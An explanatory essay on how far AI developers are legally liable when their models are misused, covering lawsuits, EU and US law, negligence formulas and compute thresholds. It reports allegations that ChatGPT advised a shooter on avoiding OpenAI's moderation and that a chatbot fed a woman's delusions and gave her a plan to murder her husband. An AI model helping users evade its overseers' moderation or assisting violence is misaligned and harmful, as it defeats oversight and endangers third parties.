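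Privacy limits what a developer can see. Some business customers choose a service where the developer keeps no record of their requests, and a hospital that sends patients' notes to a model has good reason to want that. A developer that agrees to this gives up some control for the customer's benefit, so it should check more carefully who gets the service.

### Control before and after release

A developer that hosts its model can check who opens an account, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and have software monitor conversations and pass the worrying ones to staff. But account checks don't help if a banned user can open a second account, refusals don't help if each request looks innocent, and monitoring doesn't prevent harm unless somebody acts on what it finds.

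A developer can also stage access by giving a new model to a few vetted organisations before anyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Ramakrishnan quotes the company's statement that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations, many of which maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

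Staged access keeps a dangerous tool from most criminals while still letting some people use it, which a fertiliser company can hardly do. But the developer has to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank is easy to vet, while the volunteers who maintain the cryptography library it relies on may be harder to vet and need the model just as much. Restricted release also affects other developers' legal position, because a patient suing one of them over an attack could cite Anthropic's policy as evidence that a practical precaution existed.

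For an open-weight model, nearly all of these decisions come before release. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain over the earlier model. One likely reason is that much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model much less useful to programmers.

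Moonshot launched the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. A delay like that gives a developer a short period to correct mistakes. Once the weights are public, the developer can improve the next version, but it can't recall downloaded copies or stop others from fine-tuning the model to add what the developer left out.

The publisher of an open-weight model should therefore answer mainly for what it knew and did before release. Releasing the model despite alarming test results could be a serious fault, but leaving a complaint about one user unread in December would not be a fault if the publisher could do nothing about that user. As with Tornado Cash, much depends on what honest users would have lost if the publisher had kept some control. Some of them need the weights themselves, for example to study the model or to run it where no outside company can read their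 data. A hosted model would serve the others just as well, since they only need answers.

### Lawsuits in which the user was the victim

News reports often group together all lawsuits over harm involving chatbots. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 cases against AI developers, including one brought by a pastor who blames a pulmonary embolism on ChatGPT's medical advice. Most of these cases offer little guidance on misuse, because the user was the person hurt.

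The best-known American ruling came in a case brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's role-playing chatbots. She alleged that their design led him to confuse fiction with reality. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including a product-liability claim, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also killed himself, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT.

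The families in these cases are in much the same position as those suing Amazon over sodium nitrite. In both, the company dealt directly with the person who died, which makes it easier to argue that it owed that person reasonable care. When a user attacks someone else, the victim has usually had no dealings with the company, and the company can blame the harm on the user's crime.

### Lawsuits by people whom a user harmed

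On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the victims' allegations about her use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's software had flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", and the company's investigators concluded that she posed a credible threat to real people. They allegedly recommended telling the Canadian police, but the department responsible for public relations overruled them.

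OpenAI closed the account and did not contact the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations influenced the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

Families of seven victims of a school shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in San Francisco in September. They accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. British Columbia's government has also sued, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

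OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the suits. Proctor (2026), in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reports its argument that they belong in British Columbia. OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to alert the police. *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the company denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, which California's highest court recognised in *Tarasoff*. As of early December 2026 the judge had not decided whether the suits could continue, but on 3 December she refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations secret, apart from narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons.

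OpenAI did more than the hosting company in the hospital case, because it read the warning and closed the account. The victims therefore need a court to recognise a further duty to report a dangerous user to the police. OpenAI's relationship with its users is less close than a therapist's with a patient, but closer than a shop's with a customer who pays cash and leaves, because it can read what its users write over many months.

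False alarms are a good reason to be cautious about a general duty to report. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom will commit a shooting within a year. Its software flags 45 of the 50, but it also flags one in every 100,000 of the other users, or about 5,000 people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged will commit a shooting. Automatic reports would send the police to thousands of novelists, frightened people and angry teenagers, and some users in distress would stop confiding in the chatbot.

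The objection is much weaker where trained staff have reviewed the conversations and identified one user as a credible threat. A reporting duty limited to such cases would produce few reports. It might discourage companies from employing investigators, so it would need to be paired with a duty to review serious warnings. If managers overruled the investigators to protect the company's image, as the victims allege, OpenAI can't defend that decision by appealing to users' privacy. It has a better defence if the investigators themselves decided the evidence fell short.

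The claim that ChatGPT helped the shooter doesn't depend on a duty to report. According to Bot Mutiny, *Mother Jones* found that ChatGPT had given her advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI replies that the victims quote selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that her use fell by over 90% after she complained about the newer versions.

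Those figures suggest that the refusals usually worked, which helps OpenAI. But they may also count against it, because a shop that had turned the same customer away 1,800 times would find it hard to say it had no reason to worry about her. How much the number shows depends on what the user was asking for and how many of the refusals came after OpenAI had closed her first account.

If the cases move to Canada, *Childs v. Desormeaux* will matter more than *Tarasoff*. The Canadian court excused the party's hosts and distinguished them from bars, which make money by serving customers and can watch how much they drink. OpenAI would say that it is no more responsible for an adult's crime than the hosts were, and the victims would reply that it is more like a bar because it makes money from its users and can monitor what they do.

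The suits over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, rely on less obvious warning signs. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She argues that OpenAI should have built the chatbot to alert someone when the police might need to investigate. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports a separate suit by Reese Gourley.

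A student who wanted a quiet lunch might ask that question too. It becomes alarming only alongside other messages, so the suit's strength depends on what else Ikner wrote and whether software could reasonably have connected the messages. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what he planned. That argument is stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where staff had already reviewed an account. In October, the widow was still opposing OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

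Florida has brought its own suit, but mainly under consumer-protection law. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) describes a September ruling on which court should hear it. Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over the university shooting, according to Bond.

Other plaintiffs allege that a chatbot helped create the wish to do harm. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him. If that is true, her decision depended more on the tool than the hospital attacker's did. By Feinberg's standard, such strong influence would make her choice less likely to break the causal connection.

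### Whether a harmful answer is protected speech

OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment in the Florida State University case. The widow replies that the amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Tone, who writes for the free-speech organisation FIRE, gives the fullest argument on OpenAI's side. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and an appeal court held that they could not sue its publisher. Courts have also rejected claims over suicides that families blamed on a song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Tone argues that developers facing similar claims would make their models avoid whole subjects, such as how to identify a cavity or choose a cleaning product.

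The worry about useful answers is sound, but the mushroom book is a poor comparison for a conversation in which the user says they plan a crime. Tone accepts that courts distinguish providing general information from knowingly helping with a crime, as when a stranger coaches someone through robbing a particular bank. An American court once let a claim proceed against the publisher of a manual for hired killers. Tone replies that the developer of a general model has much less reason to expect any particular crime than such a manual's author.

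That reply works when a developer releases a model, but less well once a user has described the plan to it, because the developer's software then has the information that the author lacked, even if no employee does. Courts have not settled whether a company knows what only its software has processed. They probably shouldn't treat such information as knowledge in aiding and abetting cases, since *Taamneh* requires conscious participation in the wrong. In a negligence case, it makes more sense to ask whether a reasonable developer would have used the information.

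Proving what a reasonable developer would have done is expensive. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A model that coached a user through a murder would plausibly qualify, since a person who knowingly did so would be an accomplice, but a model that told a student when the cafeteria was busy would not. The jury could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care, so liability would not be automatic.

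Ramakrishnan would also extend developers' duty of care to some purely financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer. This might help the hospital, whose lost revenue American negligence law often doesn't cover.

### What European law asks of each link

The EU's AI Act spreads duties along the chain. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, and must tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most capable models must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are among the most capable. A company that builds a model into a high-risk system must make the system safe, and a business that uses the system must follow the instructions and supervise it.

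The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model when it uses more than a third of the computing power it took to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the fine-tuner would have to use more than 10^25. Its duties would then cover only the changes it made.

This guideline is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies paperwork. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Teaching a model Estonian could take a lot of computing, while making a model much more useful to criminals could take a tiny fraction of that amount and fall far below the threshold. Zhang's proposal to base liability on who controls the changes would cover the second case, although courts would find it harder to apply than a fraction.

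The hospital's patient can't claim compensation under the Act, so would instead seek it under the revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces the EU's 1985 rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes clear that software is a product, even when a company provides it over the internet. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

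Under the directive, a company's liability also does not shrink because a third party's act helped cause the damage. In the hospital case, if a defect in the model contributed to the patient's injury, the developer could not reduce what it owed the patient by blaming the attacker.

The patient must still show that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A model that wrote working code on request did what its designers intended. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use a product, but the directive's preamble gives inattentive machine operators and children as examples of foreseeable misuse, and an extortionist is very different from either. The patient's best argument would be that the public expects a model to refuse to help with well-known kinds of crime, and that the developer knew its model failed to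 do so.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital could not use it to recover its own losses. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. That would protect the compiler's volunteers, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service could not easily call this non-commercial. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025, so a patient who alleges carelessness must rely on national law.

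### Rival proposals in the United States

American legislators disagree about whether developers should be easier to sue or harder.

| Proposal | Main backers | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley | People could sue them under federal product-liability rules |
| White House framework (March 2026) | The Trump administration | States could not penalise them for a third party's unlawful use of their models |
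| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | OpenAI | They would escape liability for certain catastrophes unless they acted intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety reports |
| Senate duty-of-care draft (September 2026) | Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating it | They would have to design the most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (autumn 2026) | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | They could face civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents |
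| CLAIM Act draft (October 2026) | Representative Lori Trahan | People harmed by AI agents could sue them more easily |

The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025), a U.S. Senate bill, covers misuse most directly. It has separate sections on developers and deployers and a title on unconscionable limits to liability. According to the UIC Law Library, it would extend liability to deployers who substantially alter or misuse a system. Like the Future of Life Institute's bill, the Act's text from the Senate Judiciary Committee would count the hospital's attacker as a deployer. That would not help a patient much if nobody could find the attacker, but the separate claim against the developer could help if the patient proved that the model was defective.

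Trahan's draft and the Hawley–Murphy bill respond mainly to agents that act on their own. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the CLAIM Act as a way to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. According to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, the Senate bill would cover operators of agents as well as developers. Criminal liability adds little for the person who sends an agent to hack a hospital, since hacking is already a crime, but it would be a large change for the developer. A bill that punished developers without requiring proof of knowledge or intent would treat a careless company like an accomplice.

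The Senate negotiators' draft concentrates on prevention. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the government could block the release of some models and that developers could challenge its decision in court. Blocking is particularly useful for open-weight models, because their release can't be reversed. But the duty would cover only catastrophic risks, such as the biological and nuclear threats Cruz has mentioned. An attack that injured one patient would probably fall outside it. The draft would also override state AI laws, and if that included state tort law, it could weaken the patient's claim. The negotiators had not published a text when Stan wrote in mid-September.

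Supporters of immunity have a reasonable case. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to protect developers from lawsuits in return for outside audits and public disclosures. This would remove the incentive to stay ignorant that worries Ramakrishnan.

Illinois SB 3444 would require too little of developers in return for immunity. A developer could gain protection for disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people by publishing reports about its safety practices, even if those practices were poor. Anthropic opposed the bill. Immunity would be easier to defend if it depended on an independent auditor's finding that the company had taken adequate precautions against the specific danger. In July 2026, Illinois adopted a different bill on advanced AI, SB 315, which requires annual outside audits from 2028, according to the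 law firm Morrison Foerster.

The White House position is hard to reconcile with what officials have since said. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. That law is mostly state tort law, so if the March framework stopped state courts from awarding damages for a third party's crime, it would remove much of what Bessent and Sacks want to rely on. The framework could also be read more narrowly, as stopping only fines and prosecutions by state governments, and Congress would need to say which it meant.

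### Applications and free releases

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, offers a simpler rule, which is to regulate applications rather than models. In a 2024 newsletter opposing a Californian AI bill, he argued that safety is a property of applications. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers had to pay for every harmful use, he argued, they would close or make motors too weak to be useful.

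The comparison suits open-weight models. Their publishers, like motor makers, can't see what people build, while the company that turns a model into a medical adviser knows what it is for and can test it for that purpose. The comparison is weaker for hosted models, because their developers do something close to running each customer's motor on their own premises, which motor makers don't do. ChatGPT is an application, so Ng's rule would not excuse OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The rule leaves a gap when somebody downloads a model and uses it directly for a crime, because the only application is the criminal's own.

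A Florida proposal takes the opposite approach and ties liability to practical control. According to Forkast, a developer could not easily shift responsibility to users if its design or safety settings had facilitated a crime. This approach fits hosted models better than Ng's rule does. For open-weight models, it would have to count the control a developer had before release, or any company could avoid liability by publishing its weights.

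In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2026) rejects the idea that publishing a model for free should protect its maker from liability. He traces that idea to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits even when they had carelessly hurt someone. American courts largely abandoned the doctrine during the twentieth century. A charity hospital's good intentions don't lessen the injury to a patient it harms, and Choi argues that the public value of donated code doesn't remove the reasons for requiring care.

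Choi is right that giving a model away for free should not excuse carelessness. That doesn't make everyone who does so liable, because reasonable care depends on what someone can do. A company that spends a hundred million dollars on training a model can afford to test how useful it is to criminals before publishing the weights. A student who posts a small model fine-tuned to write recipes doesn't have that kind of budget and has much less reason to expect a crime.

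## Whether more capable tools should send more responsibility upstream

The student who posts a recipe model has a smaller budget than the large developer and a much less capable tool. Many people think the difference in capability matters in its own right, so the maker of a more capable tool should answer for more of its misuse. But "more capable" can mean at least four things: that the worst misuse would be more harmful, that the tool adds more to what criminals could already do, that it is better at distinguishing misuse from ordinary use, or that it performs more of the wrongful act itself. The gap between a foundation model and a compiler is much larger in some of these respects than in others.

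### Four kinds of capability

A maker whose tool could contribute to thousands of deaths has more reason to be careful than one whose tool could at worst ruin a document. But severity alone hardly distinguishes the compiler from the model. The compiler's worst misuse is catastrophic too, since an attacker who wants to shut down a city's power grid with a new program will usually need to compile it. If severity alone determined responsibility, the volunteers who work on the compiler would bear more of it than almost any other toolmaker.

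Uplift is how much more harm someone can do with a tool than with the alternatives already available. A compiler gives criminals almost none, because an attacker without GCC would use Clang. A model's uplift depends on the user, and may be large for someone who can't program but small for an expert who would have written the same ransomware a few days later. The argument from uplift is that makers should answer for the additional harm their tools make possible. This explains much better than severity does why we worry more about the model than the compiler.

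A maker also has less excuse if its tool can separate harmful uses from harmless ones. A compiler can't do this reliably, but a model often can because people describe what they want in ordinary language and sometimes say why. Weil uses this point to distinguish AI from guns. Nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers already build safeguards that block some uses and allow others.

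The contrast is fair when a user announces a plan to extort a hospital. It is less convincing in computer security, where a defender and an intruder may send a model identical requests to find the flaws in the same program. The developer then has to look at the customer instead of the request, much as the morphine company could have learned more from one doctor's orders than from the tablets.

The share of the act that a tool performs is harder to assess. A compiler only translates instructions that the attacker supplies. A model can write the instructions, and an AI agent might also choose the target, break in and negotiate the ransom. The attacker who gives the order is still as guilty as if they had done all the work by hand, because an agent can't share the guilt as a hired burglar would. In that respect the agent's developer differs from someone who hires out burglars, though the developer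 may seem more like that person than like someone who sells crowbars.

When an agent does a larger share of the work in a crime, the criminal needs less skill, so the agent provides more uplift, and a developer that hosts the agent has more chances to notice the crime. Apart from these practical effects, the agent's share matters mainly when nobody ordered anything wrongful.

### More care for more dangerous tools

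Negligence law can already take these differences into account. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the appeal court's opinion in the case of the sugar sellers, gave the best-known formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking a precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident without it (*P*) and the loss an accident would cause (*L*). Failing to take the precaution is careless if

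*B* < *P* × *L*

When a precaution only reduces a risk, *P* stands for the reduction in the probability of harm. Severity raises *L*, the size of the loss. Uplift raises *P*, because a safeguard prevents more harm when criminals can't easily get the same help elsewhere. An ability to recognise misuse lowers *B*, the burden of the precaution, because the developer can stop criminals without turning away as many honest users.

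Ramakrishnan illustrates the formula with a developer choosing among three safety programmes to reduce a 2% risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The table adds two less dangerous versions of the same model and shows, in millions of dollars, how much expected harm each step up would prevent.

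| Loss in a catastrophe | Basic programme (costs 10) | Step up to advanced (costs 40 more) | Step up to comprehensive (costs 150 more) | Care the formula requires | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 20 | 10 | 8 | Basic | 20 |
| $20 billion | 200 | 100 | 80 | Advanced | 100 |
| $200 billion | 2,000 | 1,000 | 800 | Comprehensive | 200 |

The same rule therefore requires the developer to spend twenty times as much on the most dangerous version as on the least dangerous one.

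Courts have reached a similar conclusion, that the care required rises with the size of the danger. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites an Australian case, *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), for this principle. Sparks from a contractor's welding had started a fire that destroyed another company's frozen vegetables. Australia's highest court abolished a rule of strict liability for dangerous things that escape from land, partly because ordinary negligence law could require care so strict that it came close to guaranteeing safety.

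Under negligence, a developer that runs the comprehensive programme has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, but its model will still cause $200 million of harm on average (last column of the table). That is ten times as much as the least dangerous version causes, and the victims bear all of it. Strict liability would move that cost to the developer and spare victims from having to prove which precaution was missing.

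### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

Weil compares frontier AI to blasting and proposes that courts add AI development to the "abnormally dangerous activities" that already carry strict liability. Weil also compares it to keeping a pet tiger, where the owner is liable for a bite no matter how good the fence was.

Weil, like Shavell, objects that courts applying negligence examine too little of what a defendant did. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a heavy vehicle. Weil expects the same with AI. If a developer runs all the standard tests, and someone then gets around the model's refusals and uses it for an enormous scam, the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the refusals were unlikely to hold.

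Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence, because a court can find that releasing a product was careless in itself. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developers who had defended themselves by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented their model's dangerous behaviour. The developers had all argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

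These cases show that a developer can be negligent in deciding to release a model. But few models are so harmful that nobody should use them. In Weil's example, the model may be useful enough to justify releasing it despite the scam. The two scholars then disagree about who should pay for harm that was worth risking, and a better definition of negligence would not resolve that disagreement.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also proposes strict liability for some uses of AI. Henson starts from the six factors that the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists for identifying an abnormally dangerous activity:

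1. how high the risk is;
2. how great the harm is likely to be;
3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
4. how common the activity is;
5. whether the place is suitable for it;
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Henson would drop the factors about commonness and place, and add one for harm that nobody could foresee with reasonable care. The main example is hospital software that caused harm without anyone misusing it. It chose patients for extra treatment partly based on past spending, and so favoured white patients over Black ones.

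The new factor suits accidents better than misuse. Developers know that people will ask their models for help with fraud and hacking, so under Henson's test courts would tend to apply negligence to these familiar crimes and strict liability mainly to unexpected harms. Henson would also let a court stop its analysis once it found that the harm was unforeseeable. The court could then find a recipe model "abnormally dangerous" because it is erratic, even though being unpredictable doesn't by itself make it dangerous.

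### Sellers, defenders and where to draw the line

Ramakrishnan considers a narrower rule that would cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen without human help, but objects that even this rule fits existing law badly. Courts have usually imposed strict liability on people who use dangerous things rather than on those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's highest court required the danger to be part of the activity itself, and the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* explains that the danger of guns doesn't come from selling them.

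This objection is a stronger defense for a company that publishes a model's weights than for one that hosts its model. As with Ng's motors, the host runs the model for each customer, so it resembles a blasting contractor more than a shop selling dynamite. Legislators could still extend the rule to sellers.

The third *Restatement* also says that an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread. Henson replies that the second *Restatement* made aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground even though flying is common. The exception for common activities is fairest when people impose similar risks on one another, as drivers do. Hospital patients impose no such risk on AI developers, so it would be strange for patients to lose their right to compensation because a dozen companies, rather than one, had started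 doing something dangerous.

A more serious difficulty is deciding which abilities count as abnormally dangerous. Suppose everyone agrees that the ability to attack a power company without human help does. Ramakrishnan asks whether the ability to find flaws in complicated code should count too, and then whether the ability to find them in simple code should. These abilities differ mostly in how much risk they create, and courts weigh risk directly when they apply a negligence standard.

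Legislators sometimes divide a range of dangers into categories, as they did with the chemical schedules. Inspectors can identify and weigh a chemical, but nothing comparable exists for AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale like Celsius, on which each additional unit always means the same increase. Benchmark scores are related to ability but can badly misrepresent it. A law could name tasks instead of scores, but somebody would still have to decide how reliably a model must perform a task before the rule applies.

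Ramakrishnan's last objection to the narrower rule is that defenders need dangerous capabilities too. A model that finds software flaws can help people repair them as well as exploit them. Ramakrishnan quotes the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a general consensus among security specialists that publishing security tools openly does more good than harm. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the attacks its model assisted without being compensated for those it prevented.

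There is good reason to leave hacking to negligence law, since one software repair can protect every user who installs it. The case for negligence is much weaker for designing pathogens, because vaccines take longer to make and distribute than software updates, and few doctors need a model that can invent a disease. A legislature could reasonably apply strict liability to a short list of biological and chemical capabilities without extending it to everything a model might do.

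### When the loss is larger than the company

Another weakness of strict liability is that a developer can't lose more than it owns, which is a bigger problem for more dangerous tools and worst for the most dangerous ones. Ramakrishnan assumes that the developer in the example owns $5 billion, so that is the most it can lose in a $200 billion catastrophe. If it is strictly liable, moving from the basic programme to the advanced one reduces its expected payments by only 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million, but costs $40 million more, so it will stick with the basic programme.

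Suppose a court applying a negligence rule would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer could then spend the same extra $40 million to avoid all liability, saving 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives companies better incentives when a disaster could bankrupt them. It also gives a company's lawyers a stronger argument for safety, because they can tell managers that good practice will protect the business.

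But the formula calls for the comprehensive programme, which would cost the developer $190 million more than the basic one and save it at most $50 million. The developer would therefore rather risk being found careless. Neither rule produces the right amount of care on these figures. Liability of any kind deters a company less as the possible loss grows beyond what the company owns.

Weil proposes charging companies before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. This works only if such near misses are common. If there were 1,000 of them for every $200 billion catastrophe, each award would need to be about $200 million, which a developer with $5 billion in assets could pay. If there were only ten, each award would need to be $20 billion, four times the developer's assets.

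Compulsory insurance is another possibility. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal that developers carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear law, as a model, but Henson would follow it because it has a second layer of cover. If an accident costs more than the operator's own policy covers, all licensed operators contribute, up to a limit. A similar scheme would give AI companies a financial reason to care about one another's precautions, though careful companies would sometimes pay for careless ones. Insurers would also have to price disasters that have never happened.

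### Thresholds based on computing power

Laws that require precautions in advance don't depend on whether a company could pay for a disaster, but they must specify which models they cover. Legislators have mostly done this by the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

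The number of operations is a convenient test because a company can estimate it before training begins. Newsom objected that a smaller, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one. Recent evidence supports the objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some of the most capable models anywhere.

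*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training, and raises the concern that international agreements based on monitoring large computing centres may not work. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded 10^26. Even so, a threshold that legislators set to catch the most advanced models seems to miss many of them. The EU's lower threshold catches more, but also covers models that are no longer especially advanced.

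Any fixed computing threshold will become less useful as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous skill by two-thirds each year, a skill that takes 3 × 10^26 operations this year would take 10^26 next year and about 3 × 10^25 the year after. By then, a developer could build a model with that skill using well under the amount of computing set by the American thresholds.

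Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass certain levels until they could better understand and monitor their models. In the second stage, models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, which are among the abilities criminals would most want. Kaplan welcomes the discussion but points out that the measure ignores this stage.

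A rough training-compute threshold is acceptable for deciding who must write safety plans and run tests, since including a harmless model mostly just adds paperwork. It shouldn't decide who is liable, because a model that helps an extortionist attack a hospital does the same damage whether its training took more or fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Measuring uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a tool, withhold it from others, and compare what they can do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks resembled steps that someone would need to master to produce a virus.

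Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, which is not a significant difference. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people.

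This is good evidence against claims that the models of mid-2025 could turn any beginner into a competent biologist. It is weak evidence about rarer users, such as a trained biologist who lacks one skill, and about the much more capable models of late 2026. A trial like this takes months to run and report, so its results usually arrive after developers have replaced the models it tested.

Developers therefore rely heavily on quicker tests of what a model can do by itself, but these can underestimate the model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that a model may fail a long task only because the testers gave it too little computing power. One of its hacking exercises would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A company could get a reassuring result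 by setting a low token limit, so regulators should require companies to report the limit along with the score.

A finding of low uplift lowers *P*, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, so it should reduce what a developer has to spend on precautions to avoid liability. That reduction shouldn't carry over automatically to the developer's next model.

### Whether rivals make restraint pointless

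Even a developer whose model substantially helps criminals can argue that the model's lead won't last. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was "not a special model". Clark expected other companies to match it soon, and Chinese developers to publish open models with the same abilities within a year and a half. If he is right, withholding a model may seem to achieve nothing.

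Withholding a model would still delay the damage, even if a rival would eventually release a similar one. Suppose a model lets criminals do an extra $2 million of damage a month, and a rival would have released an equally useful one six months later. The first developer's release adds about $12 million of damage, rather than all the damage the model ever contributes to. The prospect of a rival's release is therefore a fair reason to limit what the developer owes, but not to excuse the developer. Defenders could also use the six months to repair their software.

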